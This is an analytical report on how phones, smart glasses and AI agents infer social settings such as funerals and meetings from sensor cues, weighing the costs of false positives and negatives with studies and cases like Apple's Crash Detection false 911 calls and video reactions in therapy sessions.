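# Asymmetric error costs when agents act on sensor-inferred social situations

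## How an agent infers a setting and acts on it

Phones, earbuds, smart glasses and software assistants can silence a call, read a message aloud, start a recording or telephone for help without waiting for an instruction. Whether anyone welcomes the action depends on the social situation, which a device can only guess from signals such as location, sound level and calendar entries. Research on such guesses belongs to context-aware computing, a field that developed in the early 1990s. Decision theory covers how to act when a guess may be wrong and one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

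A phone receives a call at 2:10 p.m. on a Tuesday. Its location estimate puts it near a church. The microphone picks up little sound, the phone has hardly moved for 15 minutes, and the calendar has an entry reading "St Mary's, 2pm". The owner may be at a funeral, but she may also be at a choir committee meeting, looking at the stained glass, or in the café next door. The phone must ring or stay silent within about a second.

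A *setting* is a social occasion, such as a funeral, that exists because the people present treat it as one. A *cue* is any signal that gives evidence about which setting is in progress. The *agent* is the device or software that acts on its own guess about the setting, here the phone. *Restraint* means holding back an action because a sensitive setting may be in progress.

### From cue to action

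Schmidt, Aidoo and colleagues (1999), in *Advanced Interaction in Context*, describe a sequence of steps from sensor to action that still fits most such devices. Software first summarises each sensor's recent readings as cues, such as the average light over about a second or the amount by which the acceleration varies. The clock and a phone's network cell count as "logical" sensors, and a calendar entry could be used in the same way. The cues together yield a list of possible situations, each with a number for the certainty that the user is in it. A short script then performs an action *n* milliseconds after the certainty of situation *v* reaches the level *p*.

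For the phone near the church, the list might give 0.15 for a funeral, 0.25 for some other quiet gathering and 0.60 for neither. A script would mute the phone if its cutoff for a funeral were 0.10, but let it ring if the cutoff were 0.50. Schmidt and colleagues leave this cutoff, *p*, to the programmer. A sensible choice is the *threshold*, the probability of a sensitive setting above which restraint has the lower expected cost. The figure of 0.15 is useful only if it is *calibrated*, meaning that about 15 in 100 such cases turn out to be funerals. The last stage is the consequence outside the device, such as a ringtone interrupting a eulogy or a parent missing a school's call because the phone is silent.

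The prototype was cruder than the architecture. Schmidt and colleagues connected a board of eight sensors and a Nokia 6110 phone to a computer, and wrote yes-or-no rules for choosing among the phone's ringing profiles. If the board was level, still and not in total darkness, the software classified the phone as being on a table. The designers assumed that a phone on a table meant a meeting, so it announced calls with a very gentle sound. They tested the prototype in an ordinary meeting room, and the profile changed to match as they moved the board from table to hand, switched off the light, walked outside and put the board in a suitcase.

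That test checks the physical guess that the phone is on a table, but not the social guess that a phone on a table means a meeting. A phone on a kitchen table also satisfies the rule. The team informally estimated a recognition rate of close to 90% for a learning version of the software, but that rate also covers only physical guesses, since the software had to distinguish between hand, table, light and dark.

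Schmidt and colleagues acknowledged that recognition can fail in several ways. Cues can be ambiguous. On a very dark night outdoors, the software may classify the phone as being in a suitcase and silence it when it should ring at full volume. Readings can also hover near a cut-off, so that a small change flips the result, or the situation may be missing from the model. The model did not include funerals, for example, but a phone in a mourner's dark pocket would still have gone silent because the software treated total darkness as a sign of being in a suitcase. An agent can therefore act correctly on a wrong inference, which is one reason to count inference errors and action errors separately.

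### The two errors

The agent may or may not infer a sensitive setting, whether or not one is in progress. In a hypothetical example, a phone receives 1,000 calls, 20 of them during a sensitive setting.

| | Sensitive setting in progress (20 calls) | No sensitive setting (980 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent infers one** (40 calls) | Correct: 16 | **False positive**: 24 |
| **Agent infers none** (960 calls) | **False negative**: 4 | Correct: 956 |

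A false positive occurs when the agent infers a sensitive setting that is not there, and a false negative occurs when it misses one that is. *Precision* is the share of the agent's positive inferences that are right, which in the table is 16 out of 40, or 40%. *Recall* is the share of real sensitive settings that the agent catches, which is 16 out of 20, or 80%.

Plain accuracy is nearly useless for this purpose. The phone in the example is right on 972 of every 1,000 calls, while a phone that never inferred a sensitive setting would be right on 980, even though it would ring at every funeral.

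If the programmer requires stronger evidence before the phone infers a setting, so that it does so for only 12 calls and is right about 10 of them, precision rises to 83% and recall falls to 50%. The phone silences 22 fewer calls unnecessarily, but 6 more ring where they should not. Precision and recall can't settle whether this is an improvement, because they treat all false positives equally and don't measure how serious a false positive is compared with a false negative.

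### Why the action matters

An inference causes harm only through what the agent then does or doesn't do, so the same mistaken inference can be trivial for one action and grave for another.

| Action in question | False positive: the agent holds back without need | False negative: the agent goes ahead during a sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Muting a phone, or letting it ring | The owner misses a call, and can return it unless it was urgent | The ringtone interrupts everyone present |
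| Speaking aloud | A reminder or message comes late | A voice breaks the silence, and bystanders may overhear something private |
| Recording | The user loses a recording that nobody can make afterwards | The agent captures people who never agreed to it, and the file outlasts the occasion |
| Calling emergency services | An injured person waits for help | Dispatchers handle a needless call, and a crew may walk in on a service |

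For ringing and speaking, the false negative usually looks like the worse mistake, though an urgent call can reverse that. A recording, such as one made at a funeral, can also have lasting effects. In *From Seeing to Acting*, a survey of smart glasses, Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026) point out that a user can retry after an incorrect answer, whereas a false memory or an unauthorised purchase can affect people long after the observation that triggered it. The people in a recording may not even know that it exists. Loeffler (2026) notes in *AI Assistants Belong in Your Ears, Not on Your Face* that the indicator light on smart glasses helps only those who can see it and know what it means.

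For emergency calls, the order of severity is reversed, and wrongly holding back is the worse error. A watch that registers a jolt and then stillness may have detected a fall, or the wearer kneeling down heavily to pray. If the agent wrongly infers a church service and doesn't call, the wearer can die. If it misses a real service and calls, the result is embarrassment and some wasted time for the dispatcher. People also collapse at funerals, so the agent can be right about the setting and still do harm by not calling. It therefore makes little sense to use one cut-off for the whole device, since a 0.15 probability of a service may be ample reason to keep a phone quiet but doesn't justify withholding an ambulance.

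Designers can also change the consequences of an error without making the guess more accurate. An early example is SenSay, a prototype phone from Carnegie Mellon University (Siewiorek, Smailagic and colleagues, 2003). The phone entered an "uninterruptible" state when its owner was in conversation or had an important event in the calendar. It then turned off the ringer and texted the caller, who could override the block in an emergency by calling again within three minutes. After a false positive, a caller who reads the text only has to call once more. But the override also lets calls through during a real funeral if the caller thinks the matter is urgent enough.

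### Studies that count the other way

In research on assistants that offer help unasked, "positive" often means "intervene". The positive class is conventionally whatever a detector looks for, and these assistants look for moments to help. Under this convention, a false positive is an unwanted interruption, and a false negative is a failure to offer help the user needed.

This nearly reverses the labels defined above. The phone that rings during the eulogy has made a false negative about the setting, but in a study of assistants the ring would count as a false positive. Precision and recall also switch roles. A cautious assistant, which speaks only when it is very sure, tends to have high precision in detecting moments to help, whereas a cautious phone, which goes quiet at the least hint of a ceremony, has high recall in detecting ceremonies.

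This report uses "false positive" and "false negative" for errors in inferring the setting, except where a study's own usage needs explaining. For errors of intervention, it uses *false alarm* when the agent takes an unwanted action and *missed help* when the agent stays silent although help was wanted. Errors of inference and intervention often occur together, but not always. An agent that fails to recognise a funeral, a false negative, causes no false alarm if no call comes in, and an agent that correctly recognises a meeting can still interrupt it with something pointless.

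### From the Nokia 6110 to Muse and Dots

The first context-aware systems used location. Dey and Häkkilä (2008), in *Context-Awareness and Mobile Devices*, start with the Active Badge of 1992, an infrared badge that located office workers indoors so that a receptionist could put a call through to the right room. The term "context-aware computing" followed in 1994. Phones added a social problem. According to *Context-Aware Telephony and Its Users*, they disrupt classes, meetings and films in large part because their owners forget to change the settings. An agent may guess wrong, but the alternative is often to rely on a person who may forget. The patent *Method for controlling operation of a mobile device by detecting usage situations* includes the example of a phone going silent in a concert.

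For SenSay, in the same period, Siewiorek and colleagues put microphones, a light sensor and accelerometers on the body and averaged up to ten minutes of data to keep the phone from switching rapidly between states. In one test, eleven people walked, sat and ran in a fixed order, and the readings gave usable cut-offs between low, medium and high activity. As with the Nokia prototype, the experiment showed that sensors can distinguish sitting from running, but it did not measure how often the uninterruptible state matched the owner's wishes. Three years later, *Context-Aware Mobile Computing* (Krause, Smailagic and Siewiorek, 2006) presented a wearable system that learned its user's preferences in each state from how the user operated it.

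Dey and Häkkilä report a study in which participants kept daily accounts of how they would have used a range of real and hypothetical applications. Some participants considered versions they would set up themselves, some considered versions that only told them about changes in context, and the rest considered versions that acted alone. Participants preferred the more proactive applications, but felt less in control as the applications became more proactive. They also wondered how they would know what an application was doing on their behalf, and why. These were judgements about imagined use, so they provide little evidence of how patient people would be after an application had silenced several of their calls.

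The hardware has since changed greatly. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve pairs of glasses released between September 2023 and June 2026. Each has three to six microphones. Eleven have a published camera resolution, from 8 to 16 megapixels, and eleven offer motion stabilisation. A camera at eye level could in principle pick up cues that the 1999 board could not, such as a coffin or a room full of people in black. But a list of components does not show what the software infers from them, and Zhang and colleagues rightly separate the features that vendors advertise from independently demonstrated behaviour. The trend is also not entirely towards more sensing. *Meta Connect 2026* (Techsponential, 2026) reports that Meta has added glasses without cameras to its range in response to privacy concerns. These glasses cannot film covertly,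 but they also lose what may be the best cue to the setting.

The personal agents of 2026, by contrast, can take many actions but have relatively few physical cues. Meta's Muse can order groceries, send emails, book appointments and phone customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). In September Meta also announced the Muse Charm, a keychain-size device for talking to the agent without a phone, and said Muse would come to its glasses in the coming months. OpenAI's Dots use their own computer, the apps a user connects and ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations. OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* adds that users choose what a dot may do alone and can pause it at any time. The examples in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* include catching an increase in an internet bill and spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event.

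In *Profoundly Proactive*, an investor's column written after early testing of Muse and Dots, Siegler (2026) says that such agents monitor inboxes, calendars and to-do lists to work out what to nudge users about, and warns that people will switch them off if they nudge too often. None of these accounts describes Muse or Dots inferring from sound, movement or images that a user is at a funeral or in a meeting. The closest they come to such a cue is the calendar, which SenSay already consulted in 2003. An agent with no model of settings behaves like one that always infers that the setting is not sensitive. It has no false positives but zero recall, so it will nudge a user during a funeral as it would at any other time, unless the user has silenced the phone.

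## Why funerals, meetings and performances are hard to sense

A funeral is harder to sense than a dark room because it depends on the people there treating it as a funeral, whereas a room is dark whatever anyone in it believes. This complicates the obvious remedy for an agent with no model of settings, which is to give it one. Philosophers, sociologists and psychologists have each described how settings depend on the people in them, and some of their accounts are more encouraging for designers than others.

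### What makes a gathering a funeral

John Searle's *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995) separates brute facts, such as the snow near the summit of Everest, from institutional facts, which exist only within human institutions. Institutional facts depend on rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". Searle's example is a dollar bill. The paper that the government's printers turn out is X, its status as money is Y, and the country where people accept it is C. For a funeral (Y), X might be people around a coffin while one of them speaks, and C would include a real death and a family that has called people together because of it. Sensors detect X and perhaps some of C, and the agent has to infer Y.

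Whether something counts as Y depends partly on what people think. In the same book, Searle imagines a cocktail party for everyone in Paris that gets out of hand and kills more people than the Battle of Austerlitz. It is still not a war, because "part of being a war is being thought to be a war". The participants must also share the attitude. Searle contrasts two violinists in an orchestra with a violinist who is practising and discovers that someone in the next room happens to be playing the same piece in time with him. A microphone in the corridor could record the same notes in both cases, but only the orchestral players are doing something together.

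Whether an event is a funeral is still a matter of fact. Searle insists that institutional facts can be objective, and gives the date of his sister's wedding as an example. An agent can therefore be wrong about a funeral, and we can count its errors. Settings can also be detectable. Vending machines recognise banknotes very reliably because governments design banknotes to be hard to mistake for anything else. Hearses and black clothes also help distinguish funerals from other events, though less strictly. Inference goes wrong when the usual objects or behaviour appear in a different context, or when people give the same status to unusual ones.

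The second possibility is more common for social occasions than for money. In *Human Social Reality and Language*, a later article, Searle concedes that a group can create a status without any existing rule. People who say they had better not decide anything until Sally arrives are already treating her as the boss. Similarly, four friends who meet in a kitchen after a death and start telling stories about the dead man may turn the evening into a wake, with no coffin, booking or calendar entry for an agent to find.

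In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman developed the term "frame", which means roughly the participants' understanding of a situation. It answers the question "What is it that's going on here?" and guides how they behave. People can also "key" an activity that already has a meaning by modeling another activity on it that they understand quite differently. A play fight is a keyed fight, and a funeral scene in a film is a keyed funeral. Keying is a serious problem for any list of cues because people reproduce the cues of the original activity, often deliberately and carefully.

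But participants usually need to know which version they are in. Goffman observed that people often set an activity off from its surroundings with conventional markers, which he called brackets. A curtain rises, a chair calls a meeting to order, or a film crew snaps a clapperboard. These markers are brief, public and often loud, so they make excellent cues, but a phone that starts listening halfway through has missed the opening one.

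Frames can also contain other frames. Diggit Magazine gives the example of a school class, which contains group work, discussion and questions. It lists a smartphone going off as a "frame break". An agent that correctly infers "class" still can't tell from that whether the pupils are chatting in groups or listening to one another in silence.

The psychologist Roger Barker, who began studying "behaviour settings" in the late 1940s, found that children's behaviour depended heavily on where they were. A behaviour setting is a standing pattern of behaviour together with the surroundings that fit it, such as a dentist's surgery, where patients get their cavities filled. On this view, location is a strong cue because the surroundings support a particular pattern of behaviour, as a church's pews, altar and timetable do. This helps explain why early location-based systems could be useful with so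 little information. But, as with the phone near St Mary's, location only narrows down what might be happening.

### Occasions that share their cues

The hardest cases are pairs of occasions that look or sound alike but call for different behaviour.

| Pair | Cues that may be the same | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| A funeral and a film scene of one | Cemetery, coffin, black clothes, weeping, a eulogy | Lights and crew, a shout of "cut", the same eulogy several times over |
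| A performance and a dress rehearsal | Hall, players, costumes, music | An audience, applause, stops and restarts |
| A meeting and the chat after it | Room, people, voices, often the calendar slot | Someone closing the meeting, people packing up, a change of subject |
| A New Orleans jazz funeral and a street parade | Brass band, dancing, a noisy moving crowd | A hearse or coffin, a route by way of a cemetery, slow hymns before the fast tunes |

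A phone on the set of a funeral scene may wrongly infer a real funeral and go silent, which is still the right action while sound is being recorded. Between takes, the actors may drink coffee and answer messages in mourning dress, and the same inference then silences the phone needlessly. The reverse problem arises when someone follows a real funeral by video link from her sofa. The agent detects a living room, a screen, organ music and a speech, much as it would if she were watching a film. The difference is that she knew the person who died, which the agent might learn from her messages over the past week but can't infer from the room.

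Most rehearsals are easy to recognise because the players keep stopping. But a dress rehearsal may run straight through in costume, with applause if the company invites friends to watch. Whether it counts as a performance may have no definite answer. The agent may not need one to decide whether to silence a phone, since a ringtone would annoy the audience either way, but it would need one to decide about recording, which a director may welcome at a rehearsal and forbid at a performance.

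The end of a meeting is sometimes easy to detect. In Searle's terms, "the meeting is adjourned" is a declaration, an utterance that makes something true by representing it as true. A system with a microphone and a transcript can detect it, but one with only a motion sensor cannot. Many meetings, though, end without a declaration. The chair may say "I think that's everything", and two people stand up, only to sit down again when a third raises one more point.

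The calendar doesn't help much here, because an entry only records a plan to meet. The entry may remain after a cancellation, and there won't be one for a meeting that two colleagues start by chance in a corridor. Barry Smith draws a similar distinction in *The Construction of Social Reality: An Exchange*, where he objects to Searle's suggestion that a blip on a computer disk can be money. Smith asks whether the blip simply represents money, and accuses Searle of confusing the records of a thing with the thing itself.

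An agent that has learned to associate funerals with silence will fail to recognise a jazz funeral, a lively wake or a burial at which relatives wail. Training data from more communities would help it to recognise these occasions. Even then, it would still have to work out how to behave, because manners differ from one funeral to another. A ringtone that would ruin a silent service may go unheard beside a brass band, and a family that has hired the band may be glad for people to film it.

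### Bellotti and Edwards's case against acting alone

Difficulties of this kind led Bellotti and Edwards (2001), in *Intelligibility and Accountability*, to a general conclusion about context-aware systems. They were responding to a proposal for building such systems from reusable software components. They describe a building that can locate people and put calls through to them. A user is dictating a document when someone elsewhere asks to speak to her. The building could connect the call, ask her permission, or tell the caller that she is unavailable.

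Their argument has four premises, which the essay does not number:

1. The right action depends on human particulars. It matters whether the user is writing her resignation letter or lecturing to a full room, how she knows the caller, and what mood she is in.
2. A system cannot sense many of these particulars or reliably infer them, because people improvise. They act on intentions, dislikes and misunderstandings that a designer cannot model in advance.
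3. Users will not fill the gap by keeping the system informed. Earlier studies had found people very poor at updating a system about themselves, even about something as stable as whose calls they would accept.
4. Acting between people is risky, and the more a system does it, the more closely its users have to watch it.

They conclude that such systems must show what they have inferred and leave the decision to the user, rather than simply act on people's behalf.

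Bellotti and Edwards give two examples for the second premise. A system can detect that people are in the same place, and perhaps that they are talking, but it cannot distinguish a speech from "an inappropriately emotional outburst". It can record that one person manages another, but it cannot sense whether the manager trusts her assistant, or with what. For the fourth premise, they describe a system at Apple that played a sound whenever someone opened a shared folder on a user's computer. The users had shared these folders voluntarily, but some were disturbed to learn how often strangers looked inside, and a few felt invaded.

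The first premise is hard to dispute. The third has held up well, since people still forget to silence their phones. But it also counts against the conclusion, because a phone that must be silenced manually will ring at a funeral if its owner forgets.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which combines the claim that the technology of the time could not detect certain things with the claim that no technology could. The example of the speech supports only the first claim. A stranger looking in at the door would usually know a speech from an outburst by the lectern, the rows of chairs and the faces of the audience, and a machine could in principle use the same light and sound. The example of trust supports the second claim better, because the stranger would not know whether the manager trusts her assistant, and the manager herself may not be sure until something goes wrong.

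The same division appears in Bellotti and Edwards's discussion of thermostats. They argue that a context-aware system can measure a room's temperature but cannot determine when the room is too hot. A woman who has just come back from a jog may find her usual setting uncomfortable, though a watch that tracks exercise could now detect the jog. They also mention two people who share a home, where one keeps turning the heating up and the other keeps turning it down. Better measurement would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how warm the home should be.

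The argument is also more convincing as a warning about how far to rely on inference than as a proof that agents should never act on it. An agent that can't be certain may still guess well enough to be useful, and a phone with an incoming call has to ring or stay silent whether or not it can identify the occasion. Bellotti and Edwards themselves accept that inference can sometimes be useful, and that devices can act alone where conditions are well defined and no human judgement is involved.

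The computer scientist Paul Dourish raised a deeper objection in *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* (2004), arguing that people produce context through the activity itself and that what counts as context changes as they go along. Designers tend instead to treat context as a stable set of facts that surrounds an activity and that software can record separately from it. For example, if someone in the chat after a meeting asks "Should we minute that?" and the others agree, they have turned the chat back into a meeting. A complete recording up to that moment would not have shown whether the chat was part of the meeting, because the participants had not yet settled it.

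On this view, the agent can also change the situation it is sensing. When a phone rings during the last minutes of a dull meeting and everybody reaches for their own, the interruption may end the meeting. In that case, the phone's inference that a meeting was in progress was correct when it rang, but the ringing made it false a few seconds later.

Dourish's point matters most at beginnings, endings and improvised occasions, when the people present are still deciding what the situation is. Nobody in the middle of a eulogy is negotiating whether this is a funeral, and mourners arrive already knowing roughly how to behave, as one would expect from Barker's standing patterns. An agent can therefore expect long stretches in which the setting is quite predictable, separated by short periods of negotiation.

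### How well multimodal models read a conversation

The sensing that Bellotti and Edwards had in mind was very limited by later standards. Multimodal models, which process images, sound and text together, can identify objects, follow speech and describe a scene in ordinary language. Software can now do much of what once required a person at the door.

Seeing what is in a scene is different from judging whether to interrupt it. In *EgoSocial* (2025), Wang, Sharma and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Google tested four models on that judgement, using video from cameras that people wore in daily life. They cut the footage into 1,500 ten-second clips of activities such as games and meals, and paired each clip with nine questions, making 13,500 pairs. The test involves eight cues, including whether someone is talking to the wearer, whether the wearer is looking at anyone, and whether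 people are standing within about 1.2 metres.

The main question is whether the wearer is in an active conversation. The researchers answer yes if she speaks or someone speaks to her at any point in the clip. They treat her as free for an assistant to approach in every other clip. Their "intervention timing" score is the share of these free clips that a model recognises as free. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.4% when given video and sound. The researchers call the score a kind of precision, but it is recall for the free clips, and it doesn't measure how often a model would interrupt a conversation.

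The low score therefore means that the model wrongly saw a conversation in about 86% of the clips without one, not that it chose the right moment only one time in seven. If the sensitive setting is a conversation, these errors are false positives. Wang and colleagues motivate their work with assistants that talk too much, but the result mostly shows errors that would make an assistant far too quiet.

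The other error can be estimated from the published figures. The percentages fit a set of 464 free clips and 1,036 conversations, and combining these counts with the paper's overall scores gives the approximate results below. EgoSoD, the researchers' own method, has a model check the individual cues and combine them before it answers. Phi-4 is a small Microsoft model.

| Model | Free clips recognised | Conversations recognised (worked out) |
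|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with EgoSoD | 24% | 97% |
| Phi-4 | 12.5% | 97% |
| Phi-4 with EgoSoD | 58% | 85% |

On these figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 73% of the clips, while a program that always answered "conversation" would have been right on 69%. Phi-4 got much better at noticing when the wearer was free, but it missed about 15% of conversations instead of 3%. The benchmark isn't designed to measure whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

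The cue questions suggest why the models leaned so far towards restraint. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly 99% of the time when the wearer was looking at someone, but only 12% of the time when she was not. It also tended to answer that people were addressing the wearer when they were talking to somebody else. Wang and colleagues found that adding a transcript to the sound and video raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's intervention score from 14% to 19%, while instructing it to consider whether people were taking turns to speak raised the score to 41%. Since that instruction did not change the video or sound, a good part of the original failure must have come from how the model used its evidence.

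These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with much stronger ones, so the 14% is a poor guide to what a 2026 assistant would score. The test's definition of success is a more lasting problem. It classes a mourner in a minute's silence as free because she isn't speaking and nobody is speaking to her, so an assistant could get every clip right and still read her a message aloud during the silence.

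The researchers also had three people label the new cues, kept answers on which at least two confidently agreed, and discarded ambiguous videos. This is a sensible way to get clean labels, but it removes the clips in which the occasion itself was unclear. They suggest that an assistant should be more cautious at a conference than in a café. The assistant would first have to know which it was in, and recognizing a café would not be enough, because a café can host a conference dinner or a wake.

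### What no sensor settles

Better perception should fix a large share of the errors described so far. With it, a system can detect the film crew behind the mourners, the empty seats at a rehearsal, the hearse in front of the band, or the sentence that closes a meeting. Engineers know how to work on these sensing problems.

Other facts cannot be observed in the room. A widow and an undertaker may stand a few feet apart at the same reception, and their glasses will record nearly the same scene. The undertaker needs to hear that the second car is late. The widow would normally want silence, but she may have kept her phone on because her son's flight is delayed. An agent may learn this from messages, from a work calendar or by being told, but a sharper camera adds almost nothing. It also adds almost nothing when the agent needs to know whether the family has agreed to a recording, because they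 may have settled that by telephone the week before.

An agent can correctly identify a situation and still not know what should happen in it. Two sisters can agree that they are at their father's funeral but disagree about whether anyone should film it. An agent could accurately predict what each would say without learning whose wish should prevail.

In the remaining cases, there is not yet a fact to detect. Suppose five colleagues are still in a meeting room at 3:05, and three of them think the meeting is over. An agent with perfect perception might report a probability of 0.6 that it has ended. That number would reflect the colleagues' split opinion, and more sensors would not move it towards 0 or 1. The probability will change when one of them picks up a coat and the others follow, or when somebody says "Before we go" and they all sit down.

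## How deployed products have misjudged settings

In most of the recorded failures, a bystander would have spotted the mistake at once. Few involve anything as subtle as five colleagues disagreeing about whether their meeting is over. Some devices misread a signal. Others read it correctly but did not account for the setting, and meeting software in particular has failed to detect when one setting changed to another. All of these failures were accidental, and none involved someone planting a cue to fool the device.

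### Skiers' falls and car crashes

Apple introduced Crash Detection in September 2022, on the iPhone 14 and that year's watches. The phone can measure forces of up to 256 times that of gravity (256 g). An Apple vice-president quoted in TechRadar's *Wild Bonaroo dancing probably didn't set off iPhone Crash Detection* said the crashes Apple was interested in had impacts of over 100 g. When the software classifies a jolt as a severe car crash, the phone sounds an alarm and gives the user 20 seconds to respond. If the user doesn't respond, it calls the emergency services and sends them its location.

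Roller coasters triggered the iPhone's crash detection within weeks of its release. Between 18 September and 9 October 2022, a dispatch centre in Ohio received 12 calls from the iPhones of people riding a coaster at the Kings Island park, according to the University of Cincinnati's *WCPO* (2022), which summarises a local television report. Jess Kropczynski, who teaches information technology at the university, commented that the feature had found "the thing it was set to find". This is true of the sensor, which detected real jolts, but the feature wrongly inferred a car crash from them, much as the 1999 prototype correctly detected a table and wrongly inferred a meeting.

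False 911 calls from Apple's crash detection increased during the ski season. Cook County, Minnesota, has about 5,200 permanent residents and a large ski resort. Its sheriff told Fox Business (*Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*) that his dispatch centre had fielded 155 false calls since 1 December. He estimated that they took nearly 30 hours of work, or about 12 minutes each. The centre has only one dispatcher on duty at a time, who is also responsible for the inmates held there.

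Dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, which has four ski resorts, received 111 automatic crash notifications in November, 338 in December and 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*. They check every one, and if the owner doesn't answer, the ski patrol goes to the phone's coordinates. The dispatch director told The Colorado Sun that the calls were diverting essential resources from people who needed them. iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* reports that neighbouring Pitkin County was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day, none from a real emergency on the slopes. Police in Vail received a similar number each day, but once two phones called at the same moment because their owners had been in a car crash. Since a few of the calls came from real crashes, dispatchers could not safely ignore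 any of them.

Uninjured skiers could have prevented most of these errors by dismissing the 20-second warning, but it failed because noticing it also depended on the setting. A driver who has had a minor bump will probably hear a phone on the dashboard, but a skier's phone is inside a padded coat or trousers. Summit County's communications director told Fox Business that people were not picking up their phones, even when dispatchers rang back. He wanted Apple to cancel the call if the phone detected that its owner was moving again, using motion data the phone already had.

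Apple sent four employees to watch the Summit County dispatchers at work for a day, according to MacRumors (2023). Apple's *About iOS 16 Updates* lists Crash Detection "optimisations" in versions 16.1.2, 16.2, 16.3.1 and 16.4, but does not describe them. MacRumors found it unclear whether the first changes had reduced false calls. Summit County's count rose between December and January, after the first update, but the increase could reflect more skiers or more new iPhones. Apple told MacRumors that the feature had already helped save several lives.

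An official at the National Emergency Number Association, which represents 911 centres, told Fox Business that people should switch the feature off or leave the device behind before skiing. But anyone who switches it off has to remember to switch it on again for the drive home, when they are most likely to need it.

### The disputed calls at Bonnaroo

In June 2023, more than 80,000 people attended the Bonnaroo music festival in Manchester, Tennessee. Cameron reports in *Nearly 1,000 accidental 911 calls were made last week during Bonnaroo* that the county's three-person emergency centre received close to 1,000 accidental calls in six days. This was three times the usual daily rate and led to more than 50 hours of overtime.

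Local officials first blamed Crash Detection. The centre's director, Scott LeDuc, said people dancing in the crowds had set it off, and on the Thursday the police asked festival-goers to disable it. LeDuc estimated that these requests cut the calls by 40 to 60%, according to 9to5Mac. He also said the centre had been able to help everyone who needed it.

By the Friday, according to Cameron, Apple was instead attributing the calls to "butt dialing", meaning that people had pressed buttons by accident. TechRadar independently reached a similar conclusion. It pointed out that a hard stop from 30 miles an hour puts about 30 g on a driver wearing a seat belt, and argued that dancing could hardly match the forces of a severe crash. It thought it more likely that people gripping their phones had held down the side button and a volume button together, which starts an emergency call.

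LeDuc's figure is the best evidence for the officials' account, because calls should fall if people switch off the feature that is making them. But the police messages also told thousands of people that their phones might be calling 911, which would have led some to check their screens or hold their phones differently. The messages also went out on the day the concerts began, when the crowd's behaviour was changing anyway. TechRadar's argument is incomplete because it compares the forces on people's bodies, and a dropped or knocked phone can receive a much sharper jolt than its owner does.

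Events elsewhere support Apple's account. Cameron notes that two summers earlier, riders at the Dollywood theme park in Tennessee had been making up to 50 accidental emergency calls a day. Crash Detection did not exist then. A month after Bonnaroo, *Oregon’s 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (Foden-Vencil, 2023) quoted a state official who linked the latest increase there to emergency shortcuts on Android phones. However, Apple had already changed the iPhone's button shortcut in iOS 16.3, earlier in 2023, to prevent accidental calls. The update required users to hold the buttons and then release them, although someone who presses them by accident will also release them eventually.

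Accidental button presses therefore seem more likely to have caused most of the calls, but neither side said how many calls each feature had placed. If people were pressing buttons, the phones had inferred nothing about crashes or concerts, and a better crash detector would not have prevented those calls.

### Fireworks in a therapy session

In July 2018 Gavin Williamson, then Britain's defence secretary, was making a statement on Syria in the House of Commons when Siri, the voice assistant on his iPhone, began to answer him aloud, apparently because it mistook "Syria" for "Siri". More accurate speech recognition would have prevented the interruption, as would checking the phone's location before it spoke.

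Apple's video reactions often recognized gestures correctly but added animations in settings where they were inappropriate. Apple released the feature in 2023 with iOS 17 and macOS Sonoma. It detects hand gestures during video calls and adds animations to the picture. One raised thumb produces a thumbs-up symbol, two produce fireworks, and a victory sign produces balloons. The feature was on by default and also worked in other companies' video apps.

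In *Inadvertent balloon drops (or, the default conundrum)*, Snell (2023) quotes a post by Matt Haughey that describes the best-known case. A friend of Haughey's was describing his trauma in an online therapy session. When the therapist asked if he was all right, he gave a thumbs-up, and fireworks went off behind his head on screen. Snell adds that his podcast colleague Myke Hurley had balloons appear during a therapy session.

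9to5Mac says that Haughey's friend raised both thumbs, the gesture for fireworks, so the software seems to have read his hands correctly. He meant that he was coping, but the software treated the gesture as a cue for celebration. A more accurate gesture detector would have set off the same fireworks. The feature also misread some gestures, as when a large thumbs-up appeared on the screen while the 9to5Mac writer was resting his face on his hands. Apple's *Add reactions during a video call* now advises users to hold their hands away from their face and pause for a moment. That advice should help with stray movements, but not when a patient deliberately gives a thumbs-up.

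Telehealth companies had to deal with Apple's video reactions, a feature they had not built. SimplePractice began to show a warning before each video call that Apple devices might display emojis and that the company had no control over the setting, MobileSyrup reports. TherapyAppointment's *Telehealth* gave users instructions for turning the reactions off. Users could do this only once a call had started, according to Halaxy's *Disable video reactions for Apple devices*. DrChrono's *How to Disable Emoji Reactions for Telehealth Visits* (2024) warns that the change affects only one device. A therapist who turned reactions off therefore still had to ask the patient to do the same at the start of the appointment.

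Apple left reactions on by default, but from iOS 17.4 it let developers have them start switched off in their own apps, as Miller explains in *Apple says video calling apps can choose to disable Reactions by default*. A user's own choice overrides the developer's. The change makes good use of an app's purpose, a cue that needs no sensor. The developer of a therapy app knows what nearly every call on it is for and can set the default to suit. Zoom's developers can't know this, because people use Zoom for both therapy and birthday parties. The change also doesn't help therapists who work over FaceTime, Apple's own video app, where reactions stay on by default.

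The control for reactions has remained clumsy. In *Control system video effects support for CMIO extension*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a virtual camera developer calls the app-level setting a crutch because users still have to hunt through the menu bar. A later Mac release, macOS Sequoia, showed an alert at the start of almost every call in some apps, offering to turn reactions on. The alert appeared even for people who had already turned them off, according to iDownloadBlog's *Does macOS Sequoia pester you with the annoying “Turn On Reactions” alert*.

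Snell had seen the problem with such alerts in 2023. People about to start a call are often late and will click "OK" on anything that gets in their way. He accepted Apple's likely reason for the original default, that people almost never find a feature that starts switched off, but he thought a device should ask permission where it might embarrass someone in front of others. He suggested asking after the call had ended, whereas Sequoia's alert came at the start.

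### Note-takers that stayed on the call

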